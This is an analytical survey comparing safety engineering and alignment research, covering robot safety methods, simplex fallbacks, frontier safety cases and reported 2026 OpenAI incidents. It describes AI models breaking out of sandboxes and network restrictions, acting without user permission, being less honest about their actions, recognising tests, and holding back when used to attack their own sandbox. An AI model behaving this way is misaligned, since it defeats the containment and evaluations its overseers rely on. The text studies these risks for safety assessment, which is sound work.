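In an example with invented numbers, a hasty policy succeeds in 90% of tasks with an average cost of 5, and a careful one succeeds in 85% with an average cost of 0.5. The limit on average cost is 1. With no penalty, the hasty policy scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.85. Because the hasty policy's cost exceeds the limit, the training program raises the penalty weight λ. At λ = 0.02, the hasty policy scores 0.90 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.82 and the careful one 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.86, so training favours the careful policy.

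Zhang and colleagues report that their method cut the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best previous method, while task success rose by 3.85%. In extreme failure scenarios, the cost was 2.20 against 71.68, according to the *SafeVLA* project page. The improvement also held in 12 combinations of three tasks and four kinds of visual change, such as changes in lighting, materials and colours, across more than 500 generated scenes.

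These are large gains in simulation, but the comparison favours SafeVLA because the previous method, FLaRe, used reinforcement learning to improve task success without addressing safety. Its training did not discourage knocking things over. After the 83.58% reduction, about a sixth of the safety cost remains. The cost is also a crude measure of harm, because the published formula gives a shifted cushion the same weight as a shifted vase.

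The larger problem for an assessor is that the constraint applies to average cost. A robot that does no damage in 99 tasks and incurs a cost of 100 in the next has an average cost of 1, which meets the limit in the example. Zhang and colleagues address this partly by provoking many kinds of unsafe behaviour during development and by testing extreme cases. They report much milder worst cases, but their training objective does not rule out a rare disaster.

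Later work has tried to close this gap. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on average cost often leave some violations or make a robot too cautious. Its method trains a second network to estimate the region in which the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. The robot learns to do its task inside that region and to return to safety near the edge. Across five benchmarks, this lowered the cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The region is a learned estimate, with no proof that it is correct.

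### A verified fallback for an unverified controller

*VLSA* makes a related criticism of SafeVLA, that nothing in the robot enforces the limits after training, so safety depends on the model's output. Control engineers have long addressed this problem with the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe.

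Borg and colleagues' safety cage switches to conventional software when an input looks unfamiliar. A simplex decision module checks the physical state instead, so it works the same way whether the complex controller is heading towards an unsafe state because of a misgeneralised goal, a perception error or a corrupted instruction.

Suppose that a delivery robot travels at 10 metres a second, can brake at 5 m/s² and needs 0.2 seconds to respond. By the same formula as for a car, its stopping distance is

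10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres.

The fallback must act when a fixed obstacle is 12 metres away, whatever the VLA proposes. If it acts at 10 metres, the robot still hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres a second. Engineers also have to allow for less favourable conditions:

| Condition | Distance at which the fallback must act |
|---|---|
| As above | 12 m |
| The decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds | 13 m |
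| The delay is 0.5 seconds | 15 m |
| The obstacle approaches at 2 metres a second | 16.4 m |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 22 m |

An assessor can check this without understanding the VLA, which makes it attractive for certification. The proof concerns a few lines of code and the physics of braking, and it holds for any user instruction. As with the safety cage, only the simple part would need a high integrity level.

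The proof assumes that the decision module has the correct distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from a camera network that has missed a person, the module will not act. Using a laser scanner or radar reduces this dependence. Disturbances such as wind or uneven ground also make the outcome uncertain. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) handles such cases by calculating in advance a fallback policy that minimises the probability of breaking a safety rule within a set time.

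A fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. A two-legged robot that cuts its motors mid-step falls over. Its fallback would have to be a controlled movement, such as putting the load down and crouching, which is much harder to verify than braking.

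*SafeLoop* (2026) applies run-time protection of this general kind to VLAs. It puts a wrapper around an unchanged model and moves the robot back when the risk rises. In 24 simulated tasks, it cut the share of runs with a hazard to the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% for one model, with about the same task success. In a comparison with other methods, it had the highest success rate and the fewest hazards to objects, although those still occurred in 6.8% of runs. A method that stopped and backtracked did slightly better at protecting the robot's body. These rates are far too high for a product, but a wrapper can remove most hazards to the robot's body without retraining the model.

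### Cleaner in a cup

A household robot, told to clear the worktop, pours an open bottle of colourless cleaning fluid into a drinking cup to save space. It moves slowly, spills nothing and stays well away from people, but someone later drinks from the cup.

These movements break no distance, speed or force limit, so a braking fallback would not trigger. SafeVLA's object cost might not register the hazard either, because it counts displaced objects unrelated to the task. *SafeLoop* reports that its wrapper does not improve the underlying model's understanding of a task. A filter for harmful language would pass the instruction, a weakness that Feng and colleagues see in safety methods borrowed from chatbots. People can also word or place instructions so that a robot does something its owner never wanted, and physical limits stop such attacks only when the resulting movement is itself dangerous.

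To forbid the action, a monitor would need to recognise the liquid, know that people drink from cups, and predict that someone may do so after the robot has left. That takes nearly as much knowledge as the VLA has, so the monitor would have to be another large learned model. *ShieldVLA* uses a model of this kind during training, when a vision-language model scores the safety of situations against a written rubric, replacing hand-defined costs. A world model could play a similar role in operation by predicting the consequences of pouring.

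Either way, the simplex argument no longer works, because the checker is as hard to verify as the controller it checks. Liu and colleagues warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified. The two models may also make the same mistakes, as separately written programs do, especially if both learned about household chemicals from the same web pages.

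A more modest option is to remove the hazard. Engineers can restrict the robot to tasks without chemicals, or the owner can keep cleaning products in a cupboard it cannot open. A safety case could rest on such a restriction, and an assessor could test it. But this works only for hazards that someone has thought of, and each restriction removes some of the flexibility that justified using a foundation model.

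## Safety cases for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend making the safety of a system depend as little as possible on its learned components. For example, keeping a household robot away from cleaning fluid makes it safer without making its neural network any more reliable. Classical assurance requires engineers to have a "near-complete understanding" of how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They recommend guarding learned components with simpler ones, some of them conventionally engineered to a high standard, as in the simplex architecture.

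A guard helps mainly if it is simple enough for engineers to understand and prove that it works, because testing it can take as long as testing the system without it. Suppose that a learned flight controller proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and that the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours. The guard may then miss only one dangerous proposal in a million. By the rule of three, testers would have to see it stop three million of them in a row, which at one per 1,000 hours takes three billion hours. An unguarded system would need the same amount of testing against that target. Testers could create dangerous proposals artificially, but they would have to know that these resemble the real ones.

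Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards cannot be that simple, because a guard for a self-driving car usually needs its own learned perception. In such cases, they look for ways to trust each learned element less, such as using several different ones or assuring perception separately for very narrow sets of operating conditions.

General-purpose systems create a more basic problem because, as with a household robot, what counts as a hazard depends on the task. A wrong drug dose from a language model is harmless in a crime novel but could kill someone in a hospital. Text also has no equivalent of a stopping distance that a few lines of code could check to determine whether an answer is dangerous.

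In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Their advice to focus on safe use works well for a hospital, which can decide who uses the model and who checks its answers. It is harder to follow when the danger arises at the model's developer, before any product exists. The first proposals for safety cases in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) were mostly about the developer.

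### From engineering to AI developers

Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published in March 2024. A developer can argue that:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- outside measures would stop it from causing one;
- it would behave well even though it could cause one;
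- AI advisers who have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

A safety case for general-purpose AI can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Engineers already use versions of the first two arguments when they design out a hazard or put a guard on a controller. The third has no close counterpart in certification, because components such as brakes do not choose how to behave. The fourth requires someone to show first that the advisers deserve trust.

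In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues argued on governance grounds, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this. They excluded companies that build products on frontier models, which made the task more manageable but left out the people who know most about how a model's answers will be used.

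Bloomfield and Rushby took up that problem the following month in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), a paper for a conference the UK's AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley. They were concerned that developers drew the boundaries of the system too narrowly and had not worked out which risks were tolerable.

Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York tried to bring the model and its surroundings back into one argument in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and technical parts of the argument, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including considering context and matching effort to risk. The group had already developed AMLAS for learned components. In the BIG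 argument, evidence about a model supports a claim about the whole system in use. A frontier model needs additional arguments about dangerous abilities that nobody designed into it.

For the hospital, a developer's tests of a language model are only one branch of the safety case. Other branches would cover how doctors use its answers, which patients it serves badly and who is responsible for a mistake. The approach addresses the complaint about narrow boundaries, but the developer of a model with millions of uses would have to write many such cases or rely on its customers to write them. Habli continued this work with two York colleagues in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on rethinking the foundations of frontier safety cases in light of how older safety-critical industries use safety cases.

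AI companies had begun to adopt the idea by then. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commitment in Anthropic's policy to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

### A case that a model cannot scheme

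Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind outlined a safety case based on a model's inability to scheme in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal the model's developer did not intend.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use |
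| Argument | Successful scheming requires stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. A model that fails tests of these abilities lacks what it needs |
| Evidence | Five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the frontier models tested showed a concerning level of either |
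| Doubt | The tests may be harder than real scheming, the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or the model may have failed on purpose |

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of a safety case's argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The step from "the model failed the tests" to "the model cannot scheme" is not deductive as it stands, but it becomes deductive if we add the premise that any model able to scheme successfully would have passed. All three doubts in the table concern that premise.

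Bloomfield and Rushby note that making a step deductive can require additional evidence. When the step goes from a test result to a claim about a model's ability, developers could train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its scores jump. A large jump would suggest that the original result understated the model's ability. A small increase would be reassuring but inconclusive, because the training might have been poor.

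Even if this safety case is sound, it covers only the models that Phuong and colleagues tested in 2025. Developers have to repeat it for each more capable successor, and once a model passes the tests, they need a different argument.

### OpenAI and the training runs of 2026

OpenAI turned to safety cases after losing control of some of its experiments. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, its next model, might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework.

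On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its actions and sometimes acted without asking the user's permission.

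On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the company's new position that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is a weaker demand than requiring full safety cases, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star" for such documentation. It acknowledges that these safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity.

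The guidelines cover training but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of technical measures:

- **Alignment:** developers check the training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block a run.
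- **Containment:** they use models from the current run, after a safety analysis, to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, and then close the gaps.
- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can alter.

Two of the three groups would suit Bloomfield and Rushby because they rely on restricting or monitoring the model rather than trusting it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the company has to rely more on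 the model's own good behaviour. A safety case for release therefore needs more arguments of the third kind, that the model itself will behave well, and engineers have no established method for making them.

### Hazards without a broken part

A safety case is only as complete as the list of hazards behind it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for hazards in the way people and machines control one another. An accident can then happen although every part did what its designers intended. OpenAI's arrangements for a training run can illustrate the four steps:

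1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be damage to another company's computers, and the hazard a model in training that can act outside its sandbox.
2. They draw the control structure. Staff can order a run to pause, and monitors send them alerts about what the model is doing.
3. They examine how each command could be unsafe. Staff might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon.
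4. They look for causes. Staff might pause too late because the alert was slow, because they took it for a false alarm, or because nobody was on duty.

Published figures allow a rough check of the third step. Help Net Security reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaced a concern. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour even if staff followed every rule. In November, IT之家 reported that OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed shortens the hour very little, because nearly all of it is spent on noticing and deciding. One of the September guidelines helps more, since under it a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

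Simon Mylius applied the full method to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He took a published scenario in which an AI agent used inside a company might leak sensitive data, listed unsafe control actions, and worked out how some of them could arise. He found causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using STPA to check the coverage of existing measures such as capability tests and emergency procedures. The study was done on paper, so it does not show that using STPA would reduce accidents.

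Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who had applied STPA to narrower uses of machine learning. Jatho's group argues that harm often comes from interactions between a model, its users and the people it affects, even when the model performs well. This supports the York group's insistence on considering the whole system.

### Failure rates and operating conditions

No authority has set a limit on how often a frontier model may cause serious harm, so a developer cannot show that its risk is below one. Even with a limit, the risk would be difficult to measure. A developer would need 3,000 comparable training runs without an escape to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 leads to one, and OpenAI had two escapes between July and September.

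Defenders of safety cases can point out that assessors of aircraft software also rely on evidence about process. But those assessors know which mistakes to expect, while OpenAI learned only in July that a sandbox was not enough, and only in September that a DNS setting could defeat its network restrictions.

Another reply is to attach the requirements to capability instead of risk. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

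perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts two limitations. The values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold of this kind can tell a developer when to produce a new safety case. It cannot tell an assessor whether the case is good enough, because it measures ability and not harm.

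The objection that general-purpose AI lacks a stable operational design domain (ODD) is easier to answer, at least for training. A chatbot's users can ask it anything, but its developer decides which computers, tools and data the model can reach during training. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a stated operating condition that engineers can test. The September escape happened because this condition did not hold, a fault that a safety case could have addressed. The condition ends when the model is released, so the objection still applies to deployed models.

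### Who checks the case

Developers write their own safety cases in most industries because they know the product best. The usual protection is a separate assessor, and UL 4600 requires that assessor to be independent. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the review takes place inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

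The vetoes do restrain the company, since one doubtful manager can stop a run. But the managers all work for a company that falls behind its competitors whenever it pauses. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that it does not rest with one level of management. In November, OpenAI added that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions. Clymer and colleagues had proposed a stronger remedy, in which reviewers also hear a "risk case" from people arguing that the system is dangerous. Outside reviewers would still need access to the evidence. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculated its perplexity figures with internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

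### A model that recognises the test

Unlike brakes, a language model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which can greatly weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose that a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, and that testers see no misbehaviour in 10,000 tests. Applied to all 10,000, the rule of three would put the rate of misbehaviour below 0.03%. But only the 500 or so tests that the model did not recognise are evidence of how it would behave in use, so the correct bound is about 0.6%, twenty times higher. If the model recognises every test, the results put no limit on its rate of misbehaviour in use.

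Any argument that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests therefore requires tracking how often the model recognises that it is being tested, as OpenAI plans to do. If developers could trust the measured share, they could use it to correct their bounds, as in this example. They look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning and neuron values, but a model may recognise a test without showing it in either. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning during training, because the model could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent.

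The engineers respond by relying on evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty. For example, a network with no internet connection stays disconnected whatever the model has recognised. Attacks on the sandbox only partly meet this standard, because OpenAI uses its own strongest models as the attackers, and a model that held back would make the sandbox look more secure than it is. People and conventional tools can test the same barriers, but they may miss gaps that a more capable model would find.

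Mowshowitz regards OpenAI's guidelines as a great improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. Airlines investigate near misses for similar reasons. A failed attempt is also some of the best evidence a developer can get about a model that behaves well whenever it knows someone is watching.

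## What the engineering and alignment surveys cite, share and leave out

OpenAI's safety cases of 2026 take their form from engineering and much of their content from alignment research. Such combinations are recent, and for most of the period since 2016 engineers and alignment researchers wrote separate surveys. The texts and reference lists of those surveys show how much each group used the other's work.

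### Three surveys of alignment

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, is a successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Schulman and Steinhardt also co-wrote. It covers four areas of research. Robustness is about making models withstand attacks and rare events. Monitoring is about finding unusual inputs and hidden functions in a model. Alignment is about giving models objectives that are hard to specify, such as human values. External safety, called systemic safety in later versions, is about the setting in which people use a model, including how well they can defend their computers. The first two areas largely overlap with the robustness and run-time detection techniques that Mohseni and colleagues review.

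*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, is much broader. It defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and sets out four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Half of the survey covers training aligned systems, and the rest covers checking and governing them afterwards. Ji and colleagues attribute misalignment partly to reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. The possible results of misalignment include power-seeking, in which a system acquires resources or influence because they help with almost any goal, and deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later.

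Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a company's research plan as well as a review of the field. It distinguishes four sources of severe harm from highly capable general-purpose AI: misuse by people, misalignment (systems knowingly acting against their developers' intentions), mistakes that a system does not recognise as harmful, and structural risks from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. The researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside partly because they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work well against them.

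Most of what the engineering surveys cover would count as mistakes in DeepMind's sense. DeepMind therefore relies on engineers to handle a problem that they consider unsolved. Ashmore and colleagues alone list 35 open challenges.

### What the engineers cite

Three of the engineering surveys contain 686 references in total. In the counts below, a reference is an alignment work if its main subjects include wrong or badly specified objectives, or human oversight of systems that may have them. It is a safety engineering work if it is a safety standard or is mainly about meeting one, analysing hazards, or assuring or certifying a system. Research on robustness, verification, testing and interpretability counts as neither, because both fields use it.

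| Survey | Version | References | Alignment works | Safety engineering works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Preprint of May 2019 | 184 | 0 | 7 |
| Huang and colleagues | Revision of 2020 | 202 | 1 | 5 |
| Mohseni and colleagues | March 2022 | 300 | 3 | 7 |

Safety engineering accounts for only 19 of the 686 references (2.8%), which is more surprising than the low numbers for alignment. Huang and colleagues cite DO-178C, a NASA tutorial on MC/DC, a report on assurance cases, Salay and Czarnecki's work on ISO 26262, and the safety framework by Zhao and colleagues. Mohseni and colleagues cite three standards and four works on applying or replacing them. None of the references in the three lists is mainly about a hazard analysis method such as STPA.

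Some entries are hard to classify. Ashmore and colleagues discuss a survey of safe reinforcement learning, which could count as alignment work because safe exploration is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. For Mohseni and colleagues, a looser rule would add Varshney's 2016 paper on safety engineering and their own earlier survey of autonomous vehicles. Both groups would still be very small with these changes.

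The surveys draw mostly on machine learning research. All three reference lists include the papers that introduced the fast gradient sign method, LIME and *DeepXplore*, but no safety standard appears in all three. The surveys belong to engineering because they assess what each technique could contribute to an assurance case or a certification process. They leave hazard analysis to others.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears in two of the reference lists. In their discussion of distribution shift, Huang and colleagues cite it and two other works to support identifying inputs on which a model should not be confident.

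Mohseni and colleagues use the paper more widely. It was one of the works they started their literature search from, along with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents. They also list it among related surveys and, when discussing design specifications, cite it for the idea of adding terms to an agent's training objective that penalise unsafe behaviour. They cover this idea in a single sentence, which also recommends simulated environments for checking training goals.

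Alignment researchers influenced the engineers more through their work on other topics. Hendrycks is the first author of 11 of the 300 works that Mohseni and colleagues cite. Ten are about robustness or detecting unusual or manipulated inputs, and only *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* covers alignment. Huang and colleagues cite Chris Olah, the second author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for a method of visualising what a network has learned.

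These counts measure borrowing in only one direction, and a single reference can matter more than ten others. The counts also depend on when a survey was written. The preprint by Ashmore and colleagues appeared two years before the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation, so it could not have cited them.

### A survey that uses both

By September 2026, the engineering and alignment literatures had moved closer together. Feng and colleagues combine engineering standards for robots with a definition of safety drawn partly from alignment research. They compare that definition with the RICE principles and broaden one of them, ethicality, into alignment with human intent over long tasks. In their view, such alignment barely matters for a classifier that labels one image at a time but is a dominant concern for a robot that works for minutes or hours.

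The engineering influence is clearest in how Feng and colleagues would measure each attribute. They would measure controllability by how often the system stays within mathematically defined safe limits and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond. To test recovery, they would introduce faults and record how often and how fast the fallback works. They also want developers to check a robot's plans against physical constraints, a check they call "action-feasibility alignment".

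Some of this exchange happens through individual researchers. Yaodong Yang of Peking University co-wrote this survey and the one by Ji and colleagues, and he worked with Ji on SafeVLA, which builds safety limits into a robot's training.

### Different assumptions

The earlier surveys differ on more than their references. The table simplifies both groups:

| | Engineering surveys | Alignment surveys |
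|---|---|---|
| Unit analysed | A learned component of a product | A model or agent that may have many uses |
| Source of requirements | The product's purpose and hazards | Human intentions and values, often inferred from feedback |
| Assumed cause of failure | Insufficient data, changed conditions, faults or outside attackers | A wrong objective, or people who misuse the system |
| Accepted evidence | Tests, proofs and monitoring results, often within an assurance case | Tests of behaviour and dangerous abilities, simulated attacks and study of the model's internals |
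| Who judges it | A certification authority or other assessor | Mostly the developer, with proposals for outside auditors and governments |
| What permits release | Acceptance of the evidence for a stated use | No common condition; developers set their own thresholds |

Engineers derive a model's requirements from those of the product it will be part of. In a typical example from Ashmore and colleagues, a company that plans to sell a self-driving car in Britain needs a model that can classify British road signs. Engineers then convey the requirements to the model through the training data. Because the requirements depend on the product, the same model may be acceptable in one system and not in another.

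Huang and colleagues are the most explicit about who judges the evidence. A manufacturer must show an authority, such as EASA or Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, that a product behaves correctly before it enters service. But they do not say how much evidence the authority should require for a neural network.

Shared vocabulary can hide these differences. Ji and colleagues use "assurance" to mean checking how well a trained system is aligned, rather than how safe it is in a particular use. Ashmore and colleagues explain that "validation" also has two meanings. In machine learning it means the checks a development team runs repeatedly during training, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A model can therefore pass the development team's validation before any independent assessment has begun.

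### A model as the adversary

None of the 686 titles in the three engineering lists mentions deception, power-seeking or reward hacking. Titles are only a rough guide to what a survey covers, but the texts help to explain the absence. Deception and power-seeking take place over many steps, but Huang and colleagues report that most research concerned networks that classify images. They leave reinforcement learning as a future challenge, noting that its objective can depend on rewards over many steps, so an analyst has to study a sequence of inputs instead of one.

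Ashmore and colleagues cover reinforcement learning and come close to discussing power-seeking in a passage on built-in tests. They suggest using existing software monitors to check, among other things, that a program is not claiming an excessive share of the system's resources. They would see such a claim as a symptom of malfunctioning software. An alignment researcher would also ask whether a capable agent was acquiring the resources because they helped it reach its goal, and whether it might learn to stay just below the monitor's limit.

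The engineers expect hostile behaviour to come from outside the system. Ashmore and colleagues write that a model's inputs in operation can differ from its training data because the data were unrepresentative, another subsystem failed, an adversary interfered or the world changed. They call changes "especially pernicious" when people have altered their behaviour in response to the model. They do not list the case of a model that changes its own behaviour in response to its testers. DeepMind's researchers plan for this case by restricting a potentially misaligned model's access and monitoring its work, much as a company would with an untrusted employee.

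This omission mattered little for the products the engineers had in mind. A pedestrian detector whose training ends before the car goes on sale has no opportunity to gather resources. The omission is serious for an agent that can write and run programs, because the statistical methods in these surveys assume that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

### Exposure, severity and the assessor

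Alignment researchers give some attention to how often people encounter a hazard and how badly it could hurt them, though engineers might object that they ignore both. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues explain risk as a product of three factors: how common a hazard is, how much people are exposed to it, and how harmful its effect is. In their example, the risk from a wet floor falls if a fan dries the floor faster or if people heed a warning sign, and it is lower for young adults than for the elderly, whom a fall would injure more seriously.

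Hendrycks and colleagues use exposure and severity, two of the factors that ISO 26262 rates to set an ASIL, to explain how their four research areas reduce risk rather than to rate a particular product. DeepMind uses severity as a threshold for inclusion, since its plan covers only harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole.

A model's test result can't be used to estimate harm without exposure, because a model can be equally aligned in two uses and do more harm in one of them. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer to one medical question in 10,000. A health service that receives a million such questions a day would get 100 dangerous answers daily, and if doctors caught 95% of them, five would still reach patients. A small publisher that asks the model 100 medical questions a day for its novels would get one dangerous answer every 100 days, and probably nobody would act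 on it.

Alignment researchers can reply that exposure matters less when a single failure could be catastrophic and nobody can predict where it will occur. That is a good reason to study the model itself, but most of the harm from a widely used model may come from far less severe failures, and estimating that harm requires information about users.

The surveys differ less on independent assessment than they first appear to, because Ji and colleagues discuss third-party auditing as part of governance. But they cannot describe an established authority whose refusal would keep a model off the market, because general-purpose AI has had no equivalent of aircraft certification. The engineering authors could take such authorities for granted.

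### Bibliometric studies

Two studies from 2025 examine much larger collections of papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety. They found much work on practical problems in current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They concluded that AI safety extends existing work on technological and system safety, and argued against defining the field by existential risk.

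This agrees with the reference lists, where robustness research is the main overlap. But the focus on peer-reviewed work affects the result, because alignment researchers publish many influential ideas as preprints, company reports or forum posts. Shared topics also do not prove that the two groups read each other's work, since an engineer and an alignment researcher can both study unusual inputs without citing any of the same sources.

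In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two.

The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the communities. If they were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be between members of the same community. If one community had 80% of the researchers, the share would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and with 90% it would be 82%. The concentration of links in a few papers is more informative because it means contact between the communities depends on a few people.

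Neither study measures the distance between alignment research and safety engineering. Roytburg and Miller compare safety with ethics, and they cover conferences where safety engineers don't usually publish. A similar study that included engineering conferences could show whether researchers like Yang are rare.

### An engineering criticism of alignment research

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compare alignment problems with real incidents. They object to treating accidents as unexpected departures from what a system's designers intended. They argue that this framing captures some of what goes wrong, but that explaining real failures also requires considering the people and organisations around the system.

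The Tempe crash supports them. The designers did not intend the software to fail to recognise a pedestrian, but they deliberately delayed braking by one second and disabled the Volvo's emergency brake. A car that did exactly what its designers intended could still have been dangerous, because those intentions were badly judged. Safety engineers have methods for finding such decisions, and Dobbe has argued elsewhere for applying Leveson's work on system safety to AI.

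The criticism also applies to later alignment surveys to the extent that they take the developer's intentions as the standard. Ji and colleagues partly avoid it by including human values and ethics in the standard, so a system could follow its developer's instructions and still be misaligned. But this broader standard does not specify which engineer should question a braking delay or who can overrule a manager who wants the delay.

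Alignment researchers could reply that better organisations cannot fix a problem they cannot see. An outside reviewer could have found Uber's delay because someone had deliberately programmed it. Nobody can review a learned objective in the same way, and a model that recognises tests could mislead even a careful, independent assessor. Research on the model therefore has to supply methods for assessors, and narrowing the problem to the gap between intention and behaviour makes that research manageable.

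This reply justifies studying learned objectives separately, but not explaining a whole accident by them. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions. An engineer would examine the faulty DNS setting and why nobody had noticed it, while an alignment researcher would ask why the model used the gap. Correcting the setting closes one route out, but changing the model's behaviour might protect against routes nobody has found yet. A complete investigation would need to cover both the setting and the behaviour.
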